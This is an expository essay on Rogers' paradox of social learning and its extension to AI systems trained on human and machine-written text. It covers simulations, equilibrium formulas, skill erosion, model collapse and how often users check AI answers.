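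Conditional learners still did better than people working alone. In one example, a learner had an 85% chance of mastering each further step, and so mastered between five and six steps alone on average. The best rule was to copy somebody after mastering fewer than fourteen steps alone. People following this rule would rightly be dissatisfied with nearly everything they achieved by themselves, because others had usually got further.

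This kind of learning may be hard to get started. Boyd and Richerson argued in 1996 that the ability to build on what others know persists more easily once it is common than it spreads while it is rare, because a lone individual with the ability has little to build on. They gave this as a reason why very few species improve on what they copy, even though animals as different as rats, pigeons and octopuses learn from their own kind.

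### Specialists

People also divide up the work of finding things out. *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners* extends Rogers' model to a more complex environment and to individuals with limited mental resources, who can learn some things for themselves and copy others. In this model, copying evolved and raised mean fitness because individuals could specialise in what they learned for themselves.

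Dividing the work is not enough by itself. Suppose there are two facts, and half the population finds out the first and copies the second while the other half does the reverse. The mean payoff is then 0.80 per fact. But someone who copies both facts gets 0.90 for each, so people start to drop their specialities and the mean falls back towards 0.70. Specialising has to make finding out easier or more accurate, as practice usually does. Boyd and Richerson's condition requires this sort of gain, such as a mycologist's ability to identify a mushroom with far less effort than the rest of us.

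### Choosing whom to copy

Copiers might also escape the paradox by picking better people to copy. In Rogers' model this fails, because more people copy until the improvement is gone. *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning* (Pérez Velilla and Smaldino, 2026) reached a different result with copiers who can see whether somebody belongs to their own group, such as their age group. Somebody at the same stage of life is more likely to face the same problems, so what works for them is more likely to work for the copier. When members of the copier's own group tend to have worse answers, the model favours copying outsiders.

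Small gains from choosing well add up. If choosing well raises the chance of getting a right answer by two percentage points each time somebody copies, and 90% of people copy, an answer passes through nine copiers on average before someone replaces it with a new one. The share of right answers then ends up eighteen points higher than among people who find out for themselves. Mixing between the groups eventually limits this gain, but even at the limit copiers do better than the others, and everyone ends up copying.

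The paradox came back only when Pérez Velilla and Smaldino gave copying a drawback that grew as more people copied. The share of copiers then rose past the level that was best for the population and stopped where copying did people no more good than finding out for themselves.

This is weaker evidence against Rogers than it seems, because the right answer for each group never changes in the model. Copies therefore never go out of date, and Rogers' own copiers also raise the mean in an unchanging world. Pérez Velilla and Smaldino say the rising cost could represent several things, including the loss of the people who keep track of change. Choosing whom to copy thus escapes the paradox in a model that omits its main cause, and the paradox returns when the model includes a cost that could represent that cause.

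Which people are worth copying also depends on how much the learners can take in. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (Taylor-Davies, 2026) simulates foragers who learn which mushrooms are edible from up to six features, such as cap colour or spots, but may notice only some of them. Using information from others helped a forager most when everyone noticed a moderate number of features. It helped less when everyone noticed very little, because they had little to teach each other, or when everyone noticed everything, because they had little need of help. As foragers became able to notice more features, selection shifted from favouring those who copied the most successful individual towards favouring those who copied the majority.

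The broadest comparison of strategies was a computer tournament that Rendell, Boyd, Cownden and others reported in *Why Copy Others?* (2010). Entrants submitted 104 strategies for a game with a hundred possible actions, whose payoffs changed from time to time. In each round a player could try a new action, observe another player, or use an action they already knew. The winning strategy, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing others and gave older information less weight.

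Copying did so well because players usually used the best action they knew, so copiers saw actions that others had already tested and chosen. But the rules that did best in the tournament tended to give their users a lower average payoff when everybody used them, because their success had depended on other entrants' exploration. This is very close to Rogers' result, even though the strategies were far more sophisticated than his.

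### Is the paradox an artefact of simple types?

Wu, Dale and Hawkins (2024), in *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence*, attribute Rogers' paradox to models that make individuals too simple. They argue that social learning is beneficial once individuals can switch between strategies or copy selectively. But part of their explanation concerns a different problem, in which imitation amplifies noisy responses, as when one nervous wildebeest sets off a stampede. Among the snerdwumps, copying fails only because the world has changed.

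Their main point, that it's hard to think of a person who never copies or one who never finds anything out, is stronger. Critical learning supports it, because a learner who copies first and finds things out when the copy fails raises the mean from 0.70 to 0.985.

The paradox depends on whether a population does more individual learning when its answers have gone bad, not on whether its members are pure types. Rogers listed this extra learning among the features his model left out. People who mix the two methods at random still get exactly the same 0.70. Pure types escaped the paradox in Franz and Nunn's simulations, where the mix of strategies responded quickly to change, and the tournament and the model with rising copying costs both show that flexible learners can fall back into something much like it.

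### Knowing that a copy has failed

Critical learners can respond to a bad answer only if they recognise it. Rendell and colleagues explicitly assume that an individual can know that a behaviour does not suit its surroundings without knowing which behaviour would. Franz and Nunn apply a penalty for testing whether a behaviour is suitable, but assume that the test never errs. *Model 18* has no real test, since the program looks up whether each simulated individual's answer is correct.

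The assumption that people can tell when a copied answer is wrong is reasonable for some answers. A shopper can use the current recall list to check a friend's claim about whether a packet of morels has been recalled. Someone who borrows a key can find out whether it opens the door without understanding how locks work.

The obvious way to test a wild mushroom is to eat it. The family in Guizhou learned that their copied answer was wrong only when they were poisoned, too late to go back to step 4. Badly prepared nardoo does its harm over weeks, so Burke and Wills could eat it every day without a clear sign that their version of the recipe had failed.

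Other mistakes never come to light. The foragers in Taylor-Davies' simulations learn the truth about a mushroom only if they eat it. A forager who throws away an edible mushroom on bad advice gets no feedback, so has no more reason to doubt the advice next time.

A learner whose tests sometimes miss errors or reject right answers falls somewhere between Rogers' copier and the ideal critical learner. One who cannot recognise failure at all is a copier, whatever they plan to do about bad answers. If everyone is like this, nobody relearns when the world changes, and the mean payoff falls from 0.985 to zero.

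## Adding an AI system that learns from everyone

The ability to recognise a failed answer matters just as much when people copy an AI system instead of one another. Collins and colleagues explored this in simulations published in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* in 2026. They extended Rogers' model with an AI that learns from the whole population, then varied how people used it, how it learned and how it affected its users.

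The simulated world has 1,000 people and one right behaviour at a time, the same for everybody. At each time step the world changes with probability 0.01, which makes everyone's behaviour wrong. A person who tries to find the new right behaviour succeeds 66% of the time. As a penalty for trying, the model reduces that chance by 5% of its value, to 62.7%.

As described earlier, people survive each step with probability 0.93 if they have the right behaviour and 0.85 if they don't. Inheritance also works as before, except that one newcomer in 200 switches to the other way of learning. Each simulation ran for 200,000 steps, and the result is the average share of people with the right behaviour over the last 50,000. Collins and colleagues call this share the population's "collective world understanding".

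When everyone learns independently, the share is 0.58. At each step 62.7% of people succeed, but 7% of those die before the count, and their replacements have not learned anything yet. Because of these deaths, the share cannot exceed 0.93 for any population in this world.

### An AI that matches the average

The first AI learns only from the population, not directly from the world. After every step it updates to match the population's average, so if 58% of people have the right behaviour, it gives the right answer with probability 0.58. People can ask it without penalty.

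Adding this AI left average understanding at about 0.58. It stayed there when Collins and colleagues raised the penalty for copying other people or made copying them less reliable, which made the AI relatively more attractive.

Although the AI has learned from a thousand people, it reproduces their mixture of right and wrong answers, so it is no more likely to be right than one person picked at random. If 58% of the population is right, both are right with probability 0.58. In the running example, the AI would therefore take the place of the random person whom Rogers' copiers copy, and the mean payoff would return to 0.70.

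An AI could instead give the answer that most of its sources support. Le simulated an AI with nine statements about each fact, using the running example's cost and rate of change, and the mean payoff still settled at 0.70. The majority is a good guide while a fact stays the same, but after the fact changes, the AI repeats the old answer until reports of the new answer outnumber reports of the old one.

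Collins and colleagues' formulas don't fully explain their own first result. In Rogers' model, copying spreads because finding out for yourself reduces the payoff of a right answer. In their formulas, it only lowers the chance of getting a right answer. An AI that matches a population in which 58% are right is worse than trying for yourself, which works 63% of the time, so by these formulas copying should do worse from the start. The average would then stay near 0.58 simply because most people never took up the AI. Collins and colleagues describe people moving back and forth between the two ways of learning, so the program may contain something that the formulas leave out. The conclusion is still sound, because the running example leads to it without this difficulty, but the simulation adds less independent support than it seems to.

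Their AI also learns only from people. Le points out that they deliberately left out models trained on text that other models wrote, though in this setup an AI's old answers can still return to it through people who copied them.

### Withholding the AI and overriding it

Collins and colleagues next tried two ways of making people more careful. In the first, the AI was unavailable whenever asking it was expected to work less often than people finding out for themselves, much as an interface might steer users away from a chatbot on questions it handles badly. People relied on the AI much less, but average understanding did not change.

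In the second, people could always ask the AI, then find out for themselves if its answer failed. This is the critical learner's strategy applied to copying an AI. It raised average understanding, though by less when the world changed very fast.

The second rule works because people who override failures, like other critical learners, end up wrong only if both the copied answer and their own attempt fail. Suppose everyone starts overriding in a population that is 58% right. The AI's answer works for nearly 58% of them, and most of the rest find the right behaviour themselves, so 84% are right. After deaths and replacements the share is 78%. The AI matches this new average, so at the next step fewer people need a second attempt and the share rises to 85%. It levels off at 89%, close to the ceiling of 93%. The same calculation gives 85% if the world changes with probability 0.1 per step, and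 71% if that probability is 0.5, because the AI's answer is then out of date half the time.

Withholding the AI does not start such a climb, because each person still makes only one attempt per step, either by asking or by finding out for themselves, and finding out succeeds at most 62.7% of the time. An AI that learns from these people has nothing better to offer them. The rule changes who copies but does not increase how much the population learns from the world.

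Advice given before somebody asks can still be useful. The rule in the simulation rated the AI as if the world had not changed since the AI's last update, so people got no warning of a change that had just happened. In the running example, where finding out always succeeds, such a warning would help a great deal. Everyone would find out in the generation after a change and ask the AI the rest of the time, for a mean payoff of 0.985, the same as critical learners get. An interface that tells users "this recall list changed yesterday" therefore helps them see when to check, which a general warning like "this AI is often wrong about recalls" does not.

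The gain from overriding depends on a strong assumption. Collins and colleagues assume that each simulated person knows, without effort or error, whether the attempt to learn has worked. They connect the strategy with Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that users be able to disregard, override or reverse an AI system's output. But the simulated people also know when to override, whereas the family in Guizhou did not.

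### Steering people towards better sources

A later simulation seems to contradict the finding that steering people doesn't help. In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), a team that includes all three people who wrote the first study, reran the simulation with three AI systems. One matched the average of the people who had copied at the previous step, another matched the average of those who had found out for themselves, and the third matched the average of everybody. People also differed in how good they were at finding things out for themselves.

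When people chose among these sources at random, average understanding settled at 0.578, almost the same as the old baseline. Bhatt and colleagues' "orchestrator" instead directs each person at each step to the source it predicts will work best. With it, average understanding rose to 0.926, even though people could copy only from those within five places of them and one of the AI systems was always unavailable.

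The difference arises because the orchestrator tracks how well each person and each way of learning is expected to perform, whereas the withholding rule only compared two averages. When 58% of people are right, the chance that all ten of someone's neighbours are wrong is less than one in 5,000, so a person who knew which neighbours were right could nearly always copy a good answer. Scores that reflect who is currently right are themselves information about the world. Somebody would have to collect them in practice, but the simulation supplies them automatically.

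Steering had a much smaller effect on real people. Bhatt and colleagues gave 80 online participants multiple-choice mathematics questions. Participants could answer each question themselves or give up points to hand it to a language model or a simulated human of average ability, whose answer they then had to accept. Those free to hand questions over got 58% right, no better than the roughly 60% in a pilot without any help. With suggestions about when to hand over and to whom, participants got about 61%, and this rose to 65.2% when those who had just got a question wrong also had to hand over the next one of that type.

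The language model, Llama-3-70B, was weaker than the participants on elementary and high-school questions and is far behind today's systems, so the exact figures have little bearing on current use. The participants' poor choices are more informative, because the simulations assume that somebody can judge when the AI is worth asking. In another version of the experiment, participants without suggestions did better when they could reject the AI's answer after seeing it than when they had to accept it. That fits the simulated advantage of overriding the AI, although people may also have used its answer to improve their own reasoning.

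### How often the AI needs to update

So far the AI has caught up with the population after every step. Real developers update their models less often because updating takes money and energy. Collins and colleagues therefore let the AI update with some fixed probability per step, in a population that overrides failed answers. Above a certain frequency, updating more often made almost no difference. Very rare updates lowered average understanding, especially when the world changed quickly.

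Their results appear as graphs, but a calculation from the stated probabilities shows the size of the effect. It assumes that everyone asks the AI first and overrides it if the answer fails:

| Chance that the world changes per step | AI updates every step | AI updates one step in ten | AI updates one step in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
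| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

In the slowly changing world, the population loses less than half a percentage point if the AI updates at only half of all steps, but 18 points if it updates as rarely as the world changes. The numbers at the bottom right are close to 0.58 because the AI is nearly always out of date in those cases, and people who can see this fall back on their own attempts.

Collins and colleagues suggest that an AI could also save effort by updating only after surprising events. It would learn nothing new from snow in Boston in January, but snow in June might mean that something important has changed. They did not simulate this.

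In the table, updating the AI more often never does harm, but this depends on the AI giving everyone equal weight and on people continuing to bring in new findings. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. In its model, each person gets one noisy clue about a fixed quantity. After that, people only average their beliefs with those of the people they listen to and with the output of an AI trained on a weighted average of everyone's beliefs. The best possible outcome is for everyone to reach the unweighted average of the original clues.

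People in this model listen mostly to their own group, so the beliefs of a large group already have too much influence. An AI that updates quickly learns these distorted beliefs, passes them back, and then trains on the result. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the AI updates too fast, no range of training weights reliably improves on having no AI across the networks they consider, but that such a range exists if it updates slowly enough. Separate AI systems, each trained on the people who know about one topic, improved learning in all of these networks.

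The two models give different results because they describe different problems. In the first, answers go out of date and people keep observing the world, so a slow AI spreads old answers. A recall list resembles this problem. In the second, nobody observes the world after the first clue, and a fast AI can only give some of the old clues more weight than they deserve. This is closer to a society arguing over evidence that it stopped collecting long ago. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that real training data over-represent some cultures and experiences, and that a single population-wide average does not show who is badly served.

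### An AI that can learn from the world

In one set of simulations by Collins and colleagues, the AI can also learn for itself. This represents systems that test code by running it, search the web or act in the physical world. At each step, the AI either copies the population's average or tries to learn the right behaviour directly. The researchers varied the penalty for trying and the chance of success.

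When the AI needed few resources to learn and was usually right, average understanding rose substantially, whether or not people overrode its failures. When it needed few resources but was often wrong, understanding fell unless people were already overriding bad answers. Needing fewer resources made this second case worse because the AI then learned for itself more often, replacing a fairly good average with its own mistakes.

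In a simplified version, where the AI always learns from the world and never copies anybody, average understanding also depends on how people use its answers. If the AI succeeds 90% of the time, average understanding is 0.83 when everyone acts on its answers and 0.89 when everyone overrides its failures. If it succeeds 30% of the time, the figures are 0.28 and 0.69. People would not necessarily stay at 0.28, since anyone who noticed that the AI was doing badly could go back to finding things out for themselves, and a population that did so would return to 0.58. The worst losses therefore occur only when people cannot see that the AI is bad or keep asking it anyway.

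People who override failures already get 0.89 from an AI that only copies them. An AI that makes its own discoveries is hardly any better for them if it is right 90% of the time, and leaves them considerably worse off if it is right 30% of the time, because they have to correct far more of its answers. People who don't check gain much more from a good self-learning AI. These results come from a world with one simple behaviour, which most people can find without help, so they don't cover discoveries that no human could make.

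### When using the AI weakens people's own learning

In all of these simulations, people stay equally good at learning on their own, however rarely they do it. Collins and colleagues then dropped this assumption and cut a person's chance of succeeding alone by a tenth each time that person learned from the AI. Someone who starts at 63% is down to 56% after one use, 30% after seven and 14% after fourteen. Fourteen steps is about the average lifespan of a person who always has the right behaviour.

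When the AI was the only source to copy, loss of skill made a population that overrode failures do worse. By a rough calculation, its average fell from 0.89 to 0.78 when the world changed with probability 0.01 per step, and from 0.85 to about 0.69 when that probability was 0.1. Both averages are still above the old baseline, but by much less.

Most people have become bad at working out what to do without the AI, but the damage is mostly hidden while the AI's answers are good, because hardly anybody needs to do it. When the world changes, the AI's answer fails for everyone at once. If people had kept their skills, 63% would find the new behaviour at the first attempt. Here fewer than a third do, and the AI that learns from them also improves more slowly.

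Collins and colleagues then let people copy one another too, which carried a larger penalty than asking the AI but did not weaken their own learning. The population gradually moved away from the AI, and average understanding stayed high. People who copied other people survived slightly more often, and newcomers took over their habits, so the shift did not require any simulated person to notice the loss of skill. Real users would have to recognise a slow decline in themselves and then choose the more demanding source, so the simulation probably makes moving away from the AI look easier than it is.

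In the last version, a population that had already sunk to the lower level eventually phased out the AI and climbed back to the higher one. Each use of the AI multiplies an individual's chance of success by 0.9, and nothing in the formula raises it again. So the recovery has to come from newcomers, who start with their full ability and replace somewhat under a tenth of the population at each step. Among real people, practice might restore a skill within one lifetime, but newcomers might never acquire it if the people who would have taught them had lost it too.

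*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) examines whether a population that adopts AI can return to independent work. In its model, each person's skill depends on how they have worked in the past, so using AI now changes how much they would benefit from working without it later. Whether the population adopts AI or returns to independent work therefore depends on the lasting effect of past choices.

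## The share of people who go on finding out

Developers take much of their training text from the web, and language models now write part of the web. Collins and colleagues' simulations left out this loop. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of the web pages open to automatic crawlers in August 2026 contained text that an AI had written or edited. This share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

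Le's November 2026 paper adds machine-written text to Rogers' model and works out what share of people go on finding facts out for themselves. In the model, a share *h* of people find out each fact they need, at cost *c*, and are always right. Everyone else asks the current AI, which takes no effort, and they are right as often as the AI is. People then write down what they believe, and developers train the next AI on this writing and on text straight from the current AI. This machine-written text makes up a share *s* of the training text. People switch to whichever way of learning gives them the higher payoff.

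Text that a person typed can still be a copy. If a shopper asks a chatbot whether a batch of morels has been recalled and posts the reply, the post only repeats what the chatbot already had, whereas a shopper who reads the official recall list and posts that the batch is on it adds new information to the training text.

### How accurate the AI becomes

People who find out write a share *h* of the human text, and human text makes up 1 − *s* of the total. The *fresh fraction*, the part of the training text that reports what someone has newly found out, is therefore

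*f* = (1 − *s*)*h*.

All of this part is right. The rest repeats the current AI, either directly or through people who asked it, so it is right with probability *a*<sub>t</sub>, the AI's present accuracy. If copying loses nothing, the share of right statements in the training text is *f* + (1 − *f*)*a*<sub>t</sub>. Le assumes that the next AI gives each answer as often as its training text does. But a fraction *u* of the facts change before people use it, so its accuracy in use is

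*a*<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 − *u*)[*f* + (1 − *f*)*a*<sub>t</sub>].

If *f* stays constant, accuracy settles at

*a* = (1 − *u*)*f* / (*u* + (1 − *u*)*f*).

This is the payoff formula for Rogers' copiers, with the fresh fraction in place of the share of people finding out. As in Rogers' model, people switch to copying until it pays no better than finding out. Setting *a* equal to 1 − *c* gives

*f*\* = *u*(1 − *c*) / (*c*(1 − *u*)) and *h*\* = *f*\* / (1 − *s*).

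The fresh fraction at equilibrium is exactly Rogers' equilibrium share, about 12%. If machines write none of the training text, 12% of people find out, as before. If machines write some of it, the same fresh fraction has to come from a smaller amount of human text, so more people find out:

| Machine-written share of training text (*s*) | Equilibrium share finding out | Accuracy of the AI | Share of all people who are right |
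|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 70% | 74% |
| 0.3 | 18% | 70% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 31% | 70% | 79% |
| 0.8 | 61% | 70% | 88% |
| above 0.88 | 100% | below 70% | 100% |

Above 0.88, there is so much machine text that the AI would be right less than 70% of the time even if everybody found things out for themselves, so nobody gains by asking it. The shares of people who find out given here are the ones a population reaches when people follow their own payoffs, and the share that would serve them best is higher.

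The mean payoff is 0.70 in every row. Le is right that machine-written text requires extra human effort, but in this version of the model that effort also gives more people the right answer, and the two effects cancel.

An AI's accuracy at equilibrium depends only on how hard it is to find things out without it. If finding something out reduces a person's payoff by 0.1, the AI settles at 90% accuracy on such questions. If it reduces the payoff by 0.5, the AI settles at 50%. So the AI is least accurate on the questions people would most like to hand over to it. Making it better at absorbing its training text does not raise its accuracy at equilibrium, just as choosing better people to copy did not help Rogers' copiers.

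In Le's model, the payoff can't stay below 0.70 for long, because anyone can go back to finding out, which yields 0.70 whatever other people do. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) drop this guarantee in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*. In their model, people work in pairs and share the benefit of what they produce. Someone who does their own work still gets less when a partner hands in poor AI output, so the average payoff can fall below its level before AI.

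Le also ran a simulation with 4,000 people and 4,000 facts. After an AI arrives, the mean payoff rises and then falls back to 0.70. Someone who finds something out helps the next AI only by writing it down. Each person writes about one randomly chosen fact per generation, so about 37% of facts receive no new human statement before the next release. Without machine text, this raises the equilibrium share from 12% to 19%.

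### How much of the training text machines write

The web gives a rough idea of *s*. Visokay and colleagues estimate 24%, and with that value the formula gives 16% for the share finding out. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, which would give 14%. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, it found such signs on over a third, which would give at least 18%. Part of the gap between the two studies may come from their methods, since the Pew study counts the pages that one detection program flagged, while Visokay and colleagues correct for the errors of two such programs.

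None of these figures measures *s* directly, because developers don't train on a random sample of pages and AI text is unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues find AI text on 11.6% of pages on the best-connected sites, such as those of Wikimedia and the European Union, and on 27.5% of pages on the least connected, such as those of small businesses. Bestvater and colleagues find it on only about 1% of US government pages.

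A page count also measures who typed the text, whereas *f* depends on where the information came from. *It's All Training* (2026) describes language models trained only on machine-written text. They came close to other open models of similar size because that text was built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, so its information came from Wikipedia's human editors and the sources they had read. If all of the text had counted towards *s*, the models should have been useless. The developers still had to add 130 documents about recent events, newer AI research and the models themselves, which the Wikipedia snapshot could not contain.

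*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difference, based on training more than a thousand models. With large amounts of training text, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same level of error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Textbooks that an AI had written from keywords worked much less well. Such textbooks can contain only what the AI already had, whereas rephrased pages pass on what their authors knew. Kang and colleagues trained each model only once, so their results don't show how errors build up over several generations.

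A doctor who reports a new finding and has a chatbot tidy the prose therefore adds to the fresh fraction, even though a detector may flag the page. The real *s* could be well below the share of pages that contain AI text. But the fresh fraction could still be small, because much human writing only repeats what an AI has said.

### Copies that lose information

When developers train each AI on the previous one's output, the models lose knowledge over the generations, starting with whatever is rare, which researchers call *model collapse*. Le argues that the term covers both outdated copies, the kind behind Rogers' paradox, and copies that are worse than the original even if the world never changes. For example, a description of a poisonous mushroom can lose the detail about the ring on its stem, even though the species hasn't changed.

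Suppose that a right statement survives copying with probability σ. The equilibrium fresh fraction in a world that never changes is then

*f*\* = (1 − *c*)(1 − σ) / (1 − (1 − *c*)σ).

Even when facts never change, the fresh fraction must be above zero if copying loses anything. If one statement in twenty is lost at each copying (σ = 0.95) and finding out still costs 0.3, the fresh fraction has to be about 10%. Rogers' copiers could safely take over in an unchanging world because their copies were perfect. When copying is imperfect, somebody must keep rediscovering the facts it loses. If facts also change with probability 0.05, the fresh fraction rises to 21%, slightly less than the sum of what copying loss and change would each require alone.

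Le compares this to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of how small populations lose complex skills. Most people who copy an expert fall a little short, and someone surpasses the expert only occasionally. In a small group, this may happen too rarely to make up for the losses.

Le measured such losses in very simple language models that predict each word mainly from the two words before it. The first model learned from part of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each later one learned from text its predecessor had generated. After twelve generations, 20% of the original rare words remained in the training text. When 10% of each generation's text came fresh from the book, 49% remained, and with 50% fresh text, 86% remained. Chance alone explains these numbers almost exactly. A word that occurs once in a text may not appear in a random sample of the same length, and it is then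 lost unless fresh text restores it.

No rare words disappeared when Le kept all the earlier texts and added each new one. This supports the main objection to alarm about model collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 research papers and found eight definitions of the term. They point out that many of the most dramatic results come from experiments that throw away all earlier data after each generation. In practice, older text stays on the internet when a new model comes out. They argue that a catastrophic decline is unlikely if old text stays available, though they expect models to lose some rare knowledge.

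An archive protects well against lossy copying but does little when facts change, because keeping all the outdated pages makes the old answer more common in the training text. Arguments that accumulated data prevent collapse usually treat what the AI should learn as fixed, so they don't settle what happens when it changes.

Estimates of how much fresh text is enough also vary. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, show that in a simplified language model some fresh data in each round can prevent collapse, even if its share shrinks over time, as long as the sample sizes are suitable. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes from a geometric analysis that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) compares collapse to the way languages change as each generation learns them from the last, which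 helps to predict what kinds of structure will disappear. These accounts take the supply of fresh text as given, whereas Le asks why anyone would keep supplying it and has people stop when they gain more by asking the AI.

### Unequal costs and majority answers

In the model so far, finding out is equally hard for everyone, which is unrealistic. Le therefore varied the difficulty from person to person, spreading it evenly between 0 and 0.6 to keep the average at 0.3, and assumed that machines write 30% of the training text.

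People who can find out easily then do so, and the rest ask the AI. Its accuracy settles at 0.81 instead of 0.70, because the person who is indifferent between finding out and asking has a cost of 0.19. The mean payoff is 0.84, compared with 0.70 without the AI. By the same formulas, about 32% of people find out. These people gain nothing from the AI, because they would have found out anyway. The payoff for someone with the highest cost, 0.6, rises from 0.40 to 0.81.

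Rogers' paradox in its strict form, where nobody ends up better off, holds only if everyone finds it equally hard to learn for themselves. When some find it harder than others, an AI that only copies people can still make them considerably better off on average, and the gains go to those who find it hardest.

Machine-written text also does harm in this version. As *s* rises from 0 to 0.6, the AI's accuracy falls from 0.84 to 0.76. By calculation, the mean payoff falls from 0.86 to 0.81 and the share of people finding out rises from 27% to 41%. Finding out is harder for the people who start doing it than for those who already did, so they start only once the AI has become less accurate.

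In Le's other change, the AI gives the majority answer among nine statements about each fact. Accuracy still settles at 70%, but the fresh fraction has to be 0.32 instead of 0.12, because just after a fact changes, the AI switches to the new answer only if at least five of the nine statements are fresh. This happens about once in 500 generations with a fresh fraction of 0.12, but about once in eight with 0.32, which is often enough to keep the AI right 70% of the time.

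About 32% of people would have to find out for themselves if machines wrote none of the text, and 46% if machines wrote 30% of it. Following the majority can also filter out occasional mistakes, but Le's simulation leaves out this advantage because the people in it who find out for themselves never make any.

### How many users must check

People can also act as critical learners towards the AI, at a cost *c*<sub>v</sub> for each check. The three ways of learning then have these payoffs:

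- Finding out without asking: 1 − *c*
- Asking and trusting the answer: *a*
- Asking and checking: 1 − *c*<sub>v</sub> − (1 − *a*)*c*

Someone who checks always ends up right, always pays for the check, and pays *c* as well whenever the AI was wrong.

Suppose the population is at the old equilibrium, where the AI is right 70% of the time. A check then saves a person from having to find out in 70% of cases, and each saving is worth 0.3. Checking is therefore better than finding out if it costs less than 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, or in general if *c*<sub>v</sub> < *c*(1 − *c*). If it costs more, checking disappears and the population stays at 0.70.

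If checking costs less, nobody finds anything out any more without asking the AI first. Some people check and the others trust the answer. For someone deciding whether to check, the gain comes when the AI is wrong, because they can then get 0.7 by finding out instead of nothing. The check is worth making only if this happens often enough to cover its cost, so the two groups do equally well when (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) = *c*<sub>v</sub>. The AI's accuracy is then

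*a* = 1 − *c*<sub>v</sub> / (1 − *c*).

With *c*<sub>v</sub> = 0.05, this gives 0.93, and the mean payoff is also 0.93. Le proves that this equilibrium is stable. If more people check, the AI gets better and checking becomes less worthwhile, so some of them stop, and the reverse happens if fewer people check.

Le does not say how many people must check for an accuracy of 0.93, but the number follows from the accuracy formula, because what checkers write counts as fresh. That accuracy needs a fresh fraction of 0.68, so 68% of users must check if machines write none of the training text, and everyone must check once the machine-written share, *s*, passes about 0.32. By Visokay and colleagues' estimate, the web has not reached that level. It would within about a year if the share of pages with AI text kept rising at its recent rate and developers trained on a representative sample of web pages.

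Most of these checks find nothing wrong. The AI errs about once in fourteen answers, so only about 5% of people have to find out for themselves in any generation. Nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, so finding them takes many checks.

The number of people who check depends heavily on how easy checking is. These figures are for *s* = 0:

| Cost of a check (*c*<sub>v</sub>) | Share who check | Share who find out after a failed check | Accuracy of the AI | Mean payoff |
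|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 68% | 5% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.10 | 32% | 5% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.15 | 19% | 4% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.20 | 13% | 4% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| above 0.21 | none (12% find out without asking) | – | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Franz and Nunn found that plain copiers displace critical learners if each test takes away a tenth of the value of a right answer and the world rarely changes. In the running example, copiers stop spreading while about a third of people still check, because by then the answers are bad enough to make checking worthwhile.

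Increasing the share of machine-written training text does less damage when people check the AI's answers. If machines write 60% of the text and everybody checks, the AI is right 88% of the time and the mean payoff is 0.92. At 90%, the AI is right only 66% of the time and nobody should trust it without checking. People who check still get a payoff of 0.85, because even an unreliable answer is useful to someone who can easily tell whether it is right.

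Few users seem to check nearly this often. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of chatbots that cite references in their answers. On every platform, participants hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. In Le's model, if 22% of people checked and nobody else found anything out, the AI would settle at 81% accuracy. If only 12% checked, it would be back at about 70%.

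The comparison is loose because people can check an answer without opening a reference, participants in a study have little to lose from a wrong answer, and the 68% depends on illustrative numbers. More worryingly, satisfaction stayed high even with systems whose references were less accurate. Le assumes that people start checking when trusting the AI serves them badly, but people who are content with wrong answers have no reason to start.

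### Tests on trained models

Le tested the effect of change on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. That is tiny by current standards, which made it practical to train 105 series of models, each ten generations long, and to measure what every model knew.

The models learned about an invented world of 2,000 people with made-up names, each living in one of 50 cities. Training texts used 16 phrasings to state where people lived ("X lives in Y", "Y is home to X"), and mentioned some people hundreds of times and others about once. Between generations, each person moved to another city with a probability that Le set. A fixed share of each new training text stated where people lived now, and the previous model generated the rest. Le then asked each model where everyone lived and counted how often it gave the person's current city and how often it gave a former one.

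In one version, every generation started again from the original OPT-125m. In the other, each model continued from the one before, so it kept what that model had learned. The table shows the results with 30% fresh text, with outdated answers in brackets:

| Chance that a person moves, per generation | Starting again each time | Continuing from the last model | Entirely fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
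| 0 | 19% (0%) | 65% (0%) | 55% |
| 0.05 | 20% (2%) | 55% (5%) | 53% |
| 0.1 | 18% (3%) | 50% (8%) | 53% |
| 0.2 | 15% (5%) | 40% (14%) | 52% |
| 0.4 | 12% (8%) | 28% (21%) | 53% |

Outdated answers became more common the faster people moved, as Rogers' model predicts, but never exceeded 3% when models trained on entirely fresh text. Models that kept what their predecessors had learned gave far more correct answers in the unchanging world, where they even did better than models trained only on fresh text. But they also retained old addresses, so their accuracy fell more when people moved.

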